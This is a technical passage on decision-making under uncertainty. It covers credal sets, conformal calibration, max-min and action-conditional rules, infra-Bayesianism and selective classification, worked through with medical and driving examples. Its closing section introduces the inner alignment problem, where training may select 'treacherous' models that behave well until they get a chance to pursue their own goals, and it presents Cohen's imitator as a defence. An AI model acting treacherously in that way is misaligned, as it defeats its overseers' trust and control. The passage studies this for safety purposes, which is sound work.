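Conformal calibration can supply one. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, consider a small model on a device and a large one in a data centre. Before deployment, they give both models the same unlabelled inputs and measure how far the two predicted distributions diverge on each input. Split conformal prediction then turns these divergences into a radius, just as it turns residuals into the half-width of a band. On a new input, the credal set contains every distribution within that radius of the small model's prediction, and it contains the large model's prediction with at least the chosen probability. In an image experiment with a 90% target, coverage stayed close to 90% for small models with accuracies from 70% to 90%. As with conformal bands, less accurate models had larger sets.

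This guarantee covers the large model's distribution, which may be wrong. If the large model puts the chance of harm at 5% when it is really 25%, a set that includes 5% and excludes 25% counts as a success. To cover the true distribution, the method needs calibration cases whose true distributions are known, but most datasets record only one outcome per case. Some researchers use items that many people have labelled and treat the vote shares as the true distribution.

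### Coverage and width in an experiment

Löhr and colleagues used two datasets of this kind in 2025 to measure how often their sets contained the true distribution. One consists of sentence pairs, and for each pair 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with about 51 human labels for each test image.

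In the table, coverage is the fraction of test items whose vote shares were in the credal set. Width is the average gap between a label's upper and lower probabilities. The first five rows use the relative-likelihood method, and the last two use ordinary ensembles.

| Method | Sentence pairs: coverage | Width | Photographs: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 85% | 0.69 | 75% | 0.23 |
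| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 71% | 0.64 | 68% | 0.18 |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 56% | 0.51 | 63% | 0.14 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 41% | 0.37 | 58% | 0.11 |
| $\alpha = 0.95$ | 26% | 0.26 | 54% | 0.08 |
| Ensemble, all distributions within the limits | 45% | 0.39 | 45% | 0.04 |
| Ensemble, only averages of the networks' predictions | 30% | 0.39 | 0% | 0.04 |

To contain the vote shares for 85% of the sentence pairs, the sets had to leave each label's probability uncertain by 0.69 on average. Coverage reached 100% only at a threshold of zero, where the sets contained every possible distribution. The coverage figures are somewhat noisy because the vote shares are estimated from a limited number of people.

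The last two rows show how much a set's shape can affect whether it contains the vote shares. Both kinds of set have the same lower and upper probabilities, but the first contains every distribution within those limits, while the second contains only weighted averages of the networks' predictions. On the photographs, the first kind contained the vote shares for 45% of the images and the second kind for none.

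The method increases coverage by including less accurate models. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.2 raised coverage of the photographs from 54% to 75%, but the average accuracy of the 20 networks fell from 91% to 77%. At the lower threshold, the least accurate network classified only 49% of the photographs correctly. A developer who deployed one of the 20 networks at random would therefore get lower accuracy, on average, at the lower threshold, despite the higher coverage.

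These accuracies also suggest that the experiment's thresholds differ from those in the definition. A network with 49% accuracy should have a relative likelihood of practically zero, not 0.2, over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. The experiment probably used an average likelihood per photograph, and Wilks's theorem does not give the coverage of a threshold on that average.

### Three ways to get one distribution

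A system that needs a single probability for each outcome has to reduce the credal set to one distribution. Huang and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

The first takes the centre of the set, meaning the average of all its members. For a set built from $M$ models, the usual substitute is the average of their predictions:

$$\bar q(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}(y).$$

The average of the models' predictions depends on how many models make each prediction. If 19 models put the chance of harm at 0.01 and one puts it at 0.30, the average is 0.0245, although the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.30.

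The second takes the member with the greatest entropy, which is the one closest to treating all outcomes as equally likely:

$$q_{\text{ME}} = \arg\max_{q \in Q} \Big(-\sum_{y} q(y)\log q(y)\Big).$$

The third is the intersection probability. It places every outcome at the same relative position between its lower and upper probabilities:

$$q^*(y) = \underline{p}(y) + \beta\big(\overline{p}(y)-\underline{p}(y)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1-\sum_y \underline{p}(y)}{\sum_y \big(\overline{p}(y)-\underline{p}(y)\big)}.$$

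The value of $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the probability of no harm is between 0.5 and 0.8, of mild harm between 0.1 and 0.4, and of severe harm between 0 and 0.1. The midpoints are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.05, which add up to only 0.95. The formula gives $\beta = 0.4/0.7$, or about 0.57, and probabilities of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.06. Averaging over the whole set gives almost the same probabilities. Maximum entropy instead gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

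Huang and colleagues found that the intersection probability had the lowest calibration error of the three, on both photographs and sentence pairs. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. A model with no calibration error is right on 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. This result is useful evidence about the distribution a system would act on, but it came from labelled test data, not from the coverage guarantee, which would have held even if that distribution had been badly calibrated.

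### A wrong choice from a set that contains the truth

We assume that the earlier patient, whose chance of harm is between 0.01 and 0.30, has a true chance of 0.25. Treatment is worth 10 if it does no harm and −50 if it does, while withholding it is worth 0 either way.

| Action | No harm | Harm | Expected value at 1% | At 15.5% | At 25% (true) | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | −50 | 9.4 | 0.7 | −5 | −8 |
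| Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of treatment is $10 - 60p$, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm $p$ is below 1/6. With two outcomes, $\beta$ is always one half, so the intersection probability is the midpoint of the interval, 0.155. At that probability treatment appears to be worth +0.7, so the system treats the patient. The true value is −5, so this choice is wrong even though the credal set contained the true distribution.

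The data in this example need not be unusual. If the true chance of harm is 25%, a group of 11 patients includes at most one case of harm about 20% of the time. The best-fitting estimate of 0.09 would be even more misleading, since it makes treatment look worth +4.5.

The midpoint is the interval's Chebyshev centre, so it is never more than 0.145 (14.5 percentage points) from the true chance of harm. But each percentage point changes the value of treatment by 0.6, so an error of that size changes it by 8.7. That is enough to reverse the decision when the break-even point is inside the interval.

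If every chance in the interval is equally likely, treatment is a good bet. It gains 0.7 on average over many such patients, despite losing on those whose risk is above 1/6. But this defense of the midpoint adds a probability distribution over the members of the set. A credal set is meant for cases where nobody can justify such a distribution, and its coverage guarantee does not supply one.

Maximum entropy gives the right answer here. It selects 0.30, the end of the interval closest to one half, and treatment then appears to be worth −8. Huang and colleagues say this method gives the most conservative decisions, but it is conservative about predictions and does not account for harm. The 2026 paper by Löhr and colleagues explains that, under the usual logarithmic penalty on forecasts, the maximum-entropy member of the set has the lowest worst-case expected penalty. The losses from a medical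 decision can be quite different from that penalty.

Suppose another treatment has a probability of success between 0.01 and 0.30, and the true probability is 0.05. Success is worth 50 and failure −10. Maximum entropy again selects 0.30, which is now the most optimistic value in the set. The treatment's expected value is +8 at that probability but −7 at the true one. The midpoint gives an expected value of −0.7, which leads to the right decision, to reject the treatment. Which reduction works better depends on the payoffs and on which probability in the set is the true one.

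### Rules that keep more than one option

Some rules compare actions under the whole set and never reduce it to one distribution. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an action $a$ if it is best under at least one member of the set:

$$\exists p \in Q \;\; \forall b:\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_p[u(b)],$$

where $u$ is the payoff and $b$ ranges over the available actions. In the original example, treatment is best if the chance of harm is below 1/6, and withholding it is best if the chance is above 1/6. Both kinds of distribution are in the set, so the rule permits both actions.

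E-admissibility is therefore an existence criterion too. Some distribution in the set justifies treatment, but it need not be the true one. Enlarging the set can only add permitted actions, so a system with weaker evidence may be allowed more of them. The rule permits only treatment with 1,100 patients and an interval of 0.077 to 0.106, but it permits either action with 11 patients.

Walley's rule, maximality, discards an action only if some single alternative is better under every member of the set. An action survives if

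$$\forall b \;\; \exists p \in Q:\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_p[u(b)].$$

An E-admissible action must be at least as good as every alternative under a single distribution, whereas a maximal action can use a different distribution for each comparison. The two rules agree when there are two actions, but with three, maximality can keep actions that E-admissibility rules out.

Interval dominance is weaker still, because it discards an action only if its highest expected value over the set is below the lowest for some alternative. Three further options for the original patient show the difference.

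| Option | No harm | Harm | Value at 1% | Value at 30% | E-admissible | Maximal | Survives interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | −50 | 9.4 | −8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half treatment, with an extra cost of 1 | 4 | −26 | 3.7 | −5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treat and pay a pointless fee of 1 | 9 | −51 | 8.4 | −9 | No | No | Yes |
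| Do not treat and pay the fee | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | No | No | No |

Half treatment is never the best option, because either full treatment or no treatment is better at every chance of harm. It is still maximal, because no single alternative beats it at every chance of harm. Half treatment is better than no treatment at 1% and better than full treatment at 30%. Treating with a pointless fee is always worse than treating without one, but interval dominance does not rule it out. Interval dominance compares only the overall ranges, −9 to 8.4 with the fee and −8 to 9.4 without it, and not the two values at each chance of harm.

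These rules are meant to discard actions that the evidence rules out, so it would be unfair to criticise them for failing to pick the right action. If the credal set contains the true distribution, the best action is best under at least one member of the set, so none of the three rules discards it. A 90% guarantee that the set contains the true distribution is therefore also a 90% guarantee that the remaining actions include the best one available.

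That is again an existence guarantee, now about actions. It is useful to a doctor who can order another test or discuss the remaining options with the patient. An automated system that must act at once has to choose one, and a rule that picks any E-admissible action could choose the treatment worth −5. Levi did not regard all E-admissible actions as equally good, and he proposed further tests to choose among them. One test compares their worst possible results. Here the worst result is −50 with treatment and 0 without it, so the test would favor not treating.

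## Choosing the action that is best in the worst case

Levi used worst results to choose among actions that had already passed another test. The max-min rule uses only worst results and selects the action whose worst result over the certified set $C$ is best.

### A floor under one action

Let $u(a,s)$ be the value, or utility, of action $a$ when the truth is $s$. If $C$ contains the truth, every action is worth at least its minimum over $C$. So if $C$ contains the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then

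$$P\Big(u(a,s) \;\ge\; \min_{s' \in C} u(a,s')\Big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

As with the bridge in the first section, this holds even if a rule picks the action after seeing $C$. So every rule has a lower bound of this kind, and the max-min rule has the highest one. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives the same short proof for prediction sets.

For the patient whose chance of harm is between 0.01 and 0.30, the lowest expected value is −8 for treatment and 0 for withholding it. Following the rule means withholding treatment, which is the right choice at the true chance of 0.25.

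With a credal set, the floor applies to the expected value, so a treatment with a floor of +3 can still harm the patient who receives it. Following the rule would also mean withholding treatment if the true chance of harm were 5%, even though its expected value would then be 7.

### Utility certificates

Kiyani and colleagues turn the floor into a number that a system can report along with its action. A utility certificate $\nu(x)$ is a value computed for each input $x$ such that

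$$P\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $a(X)$ is the action taken and $Y$ is the true label. A very low certificate is always valid, so the aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible.

If $\alpha$ is below one half, no rule that uses only the prediction sets can achieve a higher average certificate than the max-min rule under the worst distribution consistent with the sets' average coverage. Roughly, this is because the true label could always be the member of the set that is worst for the chosen action.

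They also prove that the best max-min policy can guarantee as much as the best policy of any kind, even one that uses the exact probabilities. Given any policy with a valid certificate $\nu(x)$, we can build a set for each input from the labels for which the policy's action is worth at least $\nu(x)$. By the definition of a certificate, these sets contain the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the max-min rule applied to them guarantees at least $\nu(x)$. But this result holds only for sets built around the utilities, and a set chosen to be as small as possible may leave out the label that matters most.

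### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays with four possible labels and four possible actions. The table shows the utilities.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If a patient's set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the lowest utilities of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the max-min rule selects more tests, with a certificate of 4. It selects more tests for every set with two or more labels, and selects quarantine only when the set contains just COVID-19.

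Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, works with any model that gives a probability to each label:

1. For each input and each coverage level $t$, find the highest utility that some action reaches with probability at least $t$, according to the model.
2. Set a price $\beta$ for coverage, the same for all inputs. Give each input the level $t$ that maximises this utility plus $\beta t$.
3. Put in the set every label for which the chosen action reaches that utility.
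4. For each candidate label of the new case, add the case to the calibration data with that label and find the smallest $\beta$ that gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. Keep the label if the resulting set for the new case contains it.
5. Apply the max-min rule to the labels kept.

The price in step 2 matters because protecting some patients lowers the certificate more than protecting others. Suppose the model's probabilities are exact. Half the patients have a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of COVID-19, and the other half have a 90% chance of pneumonia and a 10% chance of COVID-19. Covering both labels changes the action from no action to tests in the first group, which lowers the certificate from 10 to 4. In the second group, the action changes from antibiotics to tests, and the certificate falls only from 10 to 7. With $\alpha$ at 5%, one group can go without full coverage,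 and leaving out the first gives the best average certificate, 8.5. The hospital then sends everyone in the first group home, including the 10% who have COVID-19.

The experiment compared Risk-Averse Calibration with a system that took the action with the highest expected utility under calibrated probabilities. That system took no action for over 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. The utilities favor taking no action, since sending a healthy patient home is worth 10 and testing one is worth 4. If the only possible diagnoses are "normal" and "COVID-19", taking no action has a higher expected utility than ordering more tests until the probability of COVID-19 passes 43%. With $\alpha$ at 2%, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced the error rate to below 10% while lowering average utility by less than 5%.

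A second experiment used film recommendations. Recommending a film that the user would rate $y$ out of 5 has utility $y-3$, and recommending nothing has utility 0. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the algorithm recommended 75% fewer of the films that users had rated 1 or 2, but average utility fell by 15%.

### Losses outside the set

The max-min rule ignores what happens when the set omits the truth. This makes sense for someone who cares only about the result in 95% of cases, but the other 5% can include disasters. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* instead minimises the worst expected loss. For an action $a$, let $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ be its largest loss inside the set and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ its largest loss outside. The least favourable distribution puts as much probability as it can on the larger of the two, so the worst expected loss is

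$$\ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha\,\max\{\ell_{\text{out}}(a)-\ell_{\text{in}}(a),\,0\}.$$

One experiment used the X-ray problem with the losses for severe errors multiplied by ten. Suppose a set contains only "normal". Taking no action loses nothing if the true label is in the set and up to 100 if it is not, so its worst expected loss is $100\alpha$. Ordering more tests loses 6 if the true label is in the set and at most 3 if it is not, so its worst expected loss is 6. The new rule therefore recommends more tests once $\alpha$ exceeds 6%, while the max-min rule recommends taking no action at any $\alpha$.

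With these losses, Risk-Averse Calibration did much worse as $\alpha$ grew, while the new method stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. With the original losses, the new method also made fewer critical mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration, but its average loss was slightly higher. The theory behind the new rule assumes coverage for each individual input, which conformal calibration cannot generally provide. The practical algorithm guarantees only average coverage, so the experiments are the main evidence that it controls expected loss.

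### Risks nobody has measured yet

With a credal set, judging each action by its lowest expected value guards against a wrong probability but still accepts a known, severe risk if the average result is good. In October 2026, Löhr and colleagues combined this max-min rule with conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share $\tau$ of cases. Their rule minimises the largest expected excess loss over the credal set, where excess loss is the loss above a threshold determined from held-out data. If $\tau$ is 1, the rule reduces to max-min over expected losses. As $\tau$ approaches 0, it guards against the worst outcome that any distribution in the set allows.

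They tested it on a simulated driving task with a long safe route and a short route through three hazardous cells. The short route has the better expected reward, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. A planner that maximised expected reward took the short route however much data it had. A second planner, which minimised tail loss using the best estimates, also took the short route as long as its data contained no crash, because it estimated the risk at zero. The planner with credal sets never crashed.

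For example, after five crossings without a crash, the best estimate of the crash probability is 0, but with a relative-likelihood threshold of 0.25, the credal set runs from 0 to 24%. However, the task included a safe detour. The credal sets also have no coverage guarantee, so the planner's worst-case bound has no stated probability of holding.

### When every floor is too low

A floor protects a patient only if it is high enough. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, each with its own drug. The right drug is worth 10, the wrong one −50, and giving neither is also worth −50. The set contains both diseases, so every action has a floor of −50. The rule therefore ranks all three actions equally, as in the labelling tasks described earlier.

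Tossing a coin between the drugs raises the worst expected value to −20. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) notes that versions of the max-min rule often allow random choices like this. But half the patients would still get the wrong drug, and no calibration procedure can create an action that is tolerable under both diseases.

A system can at least detect this failure before it acts, because it computes the certificate first. It can compare the certificate with the lowest acceptable utility and flag the case if the certificate is lower.

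### A guarantee for each action

The certificate's probability is an average over all patients and actions. If a hospital treats 1,000 patients and operates on 20, a 95% guarantee allows 50 failures on average, and these could include all 20 operations. In the worked example above, the overall failure rate was 5%, but it was 10% among patients sent home.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the certificate to hold for each action separately:

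$$P\big(u(a(X),Y) \ge \nu(X) \,\big|\, a(X)=a\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The policy in the worked example would fail this requirement. Testing everyone would meet it but would lower the average certificate from 8.5 to 5.5.

The prediction sets determine which patients the system selects for surgery, so guaranteeing coverage within groups chosen in advance is not enough. If engineers enlarge the sets to make surgery safer, the max-min rule stops choosing surgery for some patients. This changes the group, so the original calibration may no longer be right.

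Zhu and colleagues handle this by giving each action its own weight on coverage and fitting all the weights together. As in Risk-Averse Calibration, they add the new case to the calibration data with each candidate label in turn. They prove that the best sets of this kind yield a policy that meets the requirement, but there may be a better policy that no such sets produce. For example, a specialised treatment might suit a few easy cases. A policy not restricted to such sets could use the treatment only in those cases, whereas the set-based method may choose a safe default for cases near the boundary.

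The finite-sample theorem states that each action meets its coverage target. However, the published proof groups patients by the action that the prices imply when the fit includes the new patient's true label. A deployed system does not have that label and bases its action on the final set, so it may take a different action from the one used in the proof.

The table compares the two methods on the X-ray task with a 95% target. Critical errors are choices with very bad results, such as taking no action for a patient with COVID-19.

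| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-Averse Calibration | 30.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 68.4% | 3.99% |
| Action-conditional method | 4.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 91.3% | 0.35% |

The actions suggest that the improvement comes from excessive caution, although Zhu and colleagues argue that it doesn't, since the average set grew by only 3.7%. The share of patients sent home without further action fell from 31% to 5%, and nearly all the rest had more tests. Testing everyone would have avoided critical errors altogether, because the utility of testing is never below 4. How much caution a hospital would want depends on the utilities, which Zhu and colleagues say came from ChatGPT.

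The new method used quarantine, which Risk-Averse Calibration never chose. On a rare action that the researchers tracked, the new method's coverage was 92.7%, compared with 87.1% for Risk-Averse Calibration, though both were below the 95% target. Rare actions are hard to calibrate because there are few examples of them. The calibration set had about 2,100 images, so at a rate of 2.7% only about 58 would lead to quarantine.

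### Worst cases over whole environments

The methods so far make one decision per case. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor, extends worst-case choice to agents that act repeatedly and learn. It starts from the realizability problem: in ordinary Bayesian learning, the agent's hypotheses should include an exact description of its environment, but the real world contains the agent itself. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

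*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* therefore uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, the hypothesis that every second bit in a stream is 0 corresponds to the set of all probability distributions with that property, whatever they imply about the other bits. For an agent that acts, a hypothesis is roughly a set of environments, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst of them. The sequence calls whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy". If the true environment is in the set, the policy's expected utility is at least the worst-case value, and it is usually higher because the true environment is not selected to be bad for the agent.

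This weakens the realizability assumption. The agent no longer needs an exact model of the world, but the property it relies on still has to be true.

Ordinary credal sets are insufficient once the agent learns something midway. In an example from the same introduction, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two environments and cannot assign probabilities to them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails, but if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows its options if the coin shows heads.

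| When judged | What it says on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Before the toss | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| After seeing heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After seeing heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails". After seeing heads, an agent that considers only the remaining rewards finds the two options equally good and may abandon its plan. The agent can avoid this by recording the expected value from the branch that did not happen, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding half of the reward on heads to these amounts reproduces the first two rows, so the agent keeps to its plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies this number, called an offset, as the difference between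 the theory and a direct use of credal sets.

An agent may also have to learn which set is correct. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this for repeated choices among options with uncertain payoffs. It compares the agent's rewards with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. This standard is easier to meet than the best result achievable in hindsight, so an agent that meets it can still miss large gains that a less cautious agent would have found.

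### Does planning for the worst lead to inaction?

Almost any action could go badly, so an agent that plans for the worst may do very little. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be perfectly safe but useless if it never acts. The action-conditional method came close to this when it ordered tests for 91% of patients.

Sometimes the problem is that the agent judges its decisions separately. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* discusses bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix. Suppose the balls are red or black, the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a winning bet pays 100. In the worst case, a bet on red has an expected value of 30, so a max-min agent refuses to pay 40 for it. It refuses to pay 40 for a bet on black for the same reason. But the two bets together cost 80 and always pay 100, so an agent that applies the max-min rule to the pair buys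 both. Infra-Bayesian agents choose whole policies, so they can account for such combinations.

Doing nothing also has a worst case. The rule favored withholding treatment from the earlier patient because withholding had a value of 0 in the table. If leaving the disease untreated had a value of −12 instead, the worst case would be −12 for withholding and −8 for treatment, so the rule would favor treatment. More evidence can also change the result to treatment. With 1,100 earlier patients instead of 11, the chance of harm is at most 0.106, and treatment has a value of at least 3.6.

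A less cautious rule, minimax regret, picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. For the original patient, treatment can fall short by up to 8 and withholding it by up to 9.4, so this rule selects treatment. At the true chance of harm, treatment is worth −5. The agent has given up a guaranteed minimum result in exchange for a limit on its regret. The robust bandits paper points out that natural axioms about preferences imply the max-min rule for credal sets, so anyone who rejects the max-min rule has to reject at least one axiom.

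Infra-Bayesianism also lets an agent assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses and take the worst case only within each one. Suppose a casino game pays 0.6 on average and walking away always pays 0.1. The agent gives 95% probability to the hypothesis that the game is normal, and 5% to a hypothesis under which the casino may keep all winnings. Playing scores 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the agent plays. If the agent instead puts both possibilities into a single set without probabilities, the worst case for playing is 0, so the agent walks away. The same suspicion about the casino can therefore have almost no effect on the agent's choice or determine it entirely, depending on whether the designer was willing to give it a probability.

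## Acting only where the plausible models agree

The max-min rule always returns an action, even when every action has a bad worst case. A system that may abstain can instead act only when every model in the certified set supports the action, and otherwise do nothing or ask a person.

### Unanimous answers

The simplest case is a version space that contains the true hypothesis. If every member gives an input the same label, that label is correct, because the true hypothesis is one of them. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a classifier that labels only these inputs and rejects the rest. In the example of Aldo's water sport, the six surviving hypotheses agreed on 40 of the 96 kinds of day. The classifier would label those 40 correctly, whichever of the six it used.

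No method that is certain to be right can answer more often than one that answers whenever all the surviving hypotheses agree. Suppose a method labels a day on which two surviving hypotheses disagree. The data fit both hypotheses, so either could be true, and in one of those cases the label is wrong.

The error bounds for version spaces held only on the training distribution, but a unanimous answer is correct on any input, so a change in the inputs affects only how often the system answers. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "run to the right" lead to different moves when the coin is moved, so an agent that kept both hypotheses would stop and ask.

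El-Yaniv and Wiener call the share of inputs that the classifier answers its coverage, but "answer rate" avoids confusion with the coverage of a set. With $m$ random training examples, a finite class $H$ and a set $X$ of possible inputs, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{answer rate} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{m}\Big(\ln 2\cdot\min\{|H|,|X|\}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

For Aldo, the smaller of the two sizes is 96, so 696 examples guarantee a 90% answer rate with 95% confidence. A learner that answers everything needed only 99 examples to guarantee an error of at most 10%. The gap grows with the size of the class. For $2^{20}$ hypotheses and at least as many inputs, guaranteeing a 99% answer rate takes about 73 million examples, while guaranteeing an error of at most 1% takes 1,686.

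Requiring unanimity leads to so much abstention because a single surviving hypothesis can block an answer. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 switches is faulty, and a learner has seen 400 that work. Each of the other 600 is faulty under one surviving hypothesis, so the learner must abstain on all 600. A learner that called every switch sound would be wrong about only one of the 1,000. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class like this to prove that their bound is tight up to a constant factor.

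With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no useful guarantee. For example, when the points lie on two facing arcs separated by an unknown straight line, the answer rate is zero however many examples the learner has. But there is a proven guarantee for data from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. For straight-line classifiers, the agreement check is fast. The system adds the new point to the training data with each label in turn, and rejects the point if a line can separate the classes both times.

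Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, count abstentions instead of measuring their share. An adversary may choose the inputs, and the learner must either answer accurately or abstain. When it abstains, it sees the right answer. With a finite hypothesis class $H$ and no noise, each abstention rules out at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most $|H|-1$ times.

In their example, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner abstains at most 89 times before predicting every evening correctly. Memorising the outcome for each group of patrons could require 1,024 abstentions.

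Some classes require far more abstentions. To learn which of $n$ yes-or-no conditions a rule requires, a learner that may guess makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million abstentions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies the cases in between, where a learner may make a limited number of mistakes to reduce abstentions.

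All these guarantees assume realizability. When Aldo liked "sunny or cloudy" days, all 32 surviving hypotheses made the same wrong prediction about the rainy day, so checking for agreement would not have caught the error. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption and gives a weaker guarantee. Where its classifier answers, it does as well as the best hypothesis in the class, which may still be poor.

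### An imitator that asks

People's choices are partly random, so one surprising choice does not refute a model of a person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) adapts the agreement rule to this case. The learner, called the imitator, gradually takes over decisions from a human demonstrator and cannot start over after a mistake.

The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Every model gives a probability to each action in each situation. At each step, the imitator does the following:

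1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The third model stays because its weight is above its threshold of 0.095. The fourth is dropped because its weight is below its threshold of 0.1. The three remaining models predict whether the sales representative will quote the standard price or offer a discount.

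| | Standard price | Discount | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Third model | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the second model is true, the representative offers a discount 40% of the time. The imitator offers one on its own 10% of the time and passes the decision to the representative 40% of the time, which leads to a discount in another 16% of cases. Clients therefore get discounts 26% of the time. The combined system does not copy the representative exactly until the models agree.

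If the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability in a column can't exceed the true model's probability, so the imitator on its own is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. Suppose the representative would never threaten a client. The true model gives threats a probability of 0, and so does the imitator, even if every other kept model gives them a probability of 1. The bad models can only make the imitator ask more often. An existence guarantee is therefore enough here, although it was too weak to support a random pick or a vote.

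Whether the true model stays in the set depends on $\alpha$ and on the true model's prior weight $w$. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{the true model is kept at every step}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

A second theorem limits the asking. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal A|$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

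The right-hand side is finite, so the imitator must ask more rarely over time, but it need not stop. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking indefinitely.

A third theorem covers whole sequences of events. When the decisions it hands over are included, the system's probability of taking an action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times the demonstrator's. These factors multiply over time, so an unlikely event can become more likely. But the theorem shows that as an event's probability under the demonstrator approaches zero, so does the bound on its probability under the imitator. The result requires the true model to stay in the set and the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

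In practice the third bound is very weak. With two actions, $w=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and only 100 steps, it falls below 1 only for events with a probability under about $10^{-461}$, so it protects only against things the demonstrator would essentially never do. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\alpha$ "unfortunate" and do not know whether it can be improved.

Their simulation suggests that the algorithm performs much better than its bounds guarantee. In it, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, with fixed probabilities for each client. The imitator had 531,441 possible models of the agent and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. With equal prior weights, the chance of ever losing the true model is at most about five in a billion. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked the agent 487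 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. For the same settings, the bound on the sum of cubed asking probabilities is about $2\times10^{50}$. But the imitator's list of models included the true one and was short enough for a computer to handle in full.

### The debate over the imitator

Cohen presented the algorithm on a forum in 2021 under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model with goals of its own, which behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do something else. People on the forum called such models treacherous. Cohen's imitator keeps a set of models instead of choosing one, and a treacherous model can cause an action only if all the others in the set, including the true one, give that action some probability.

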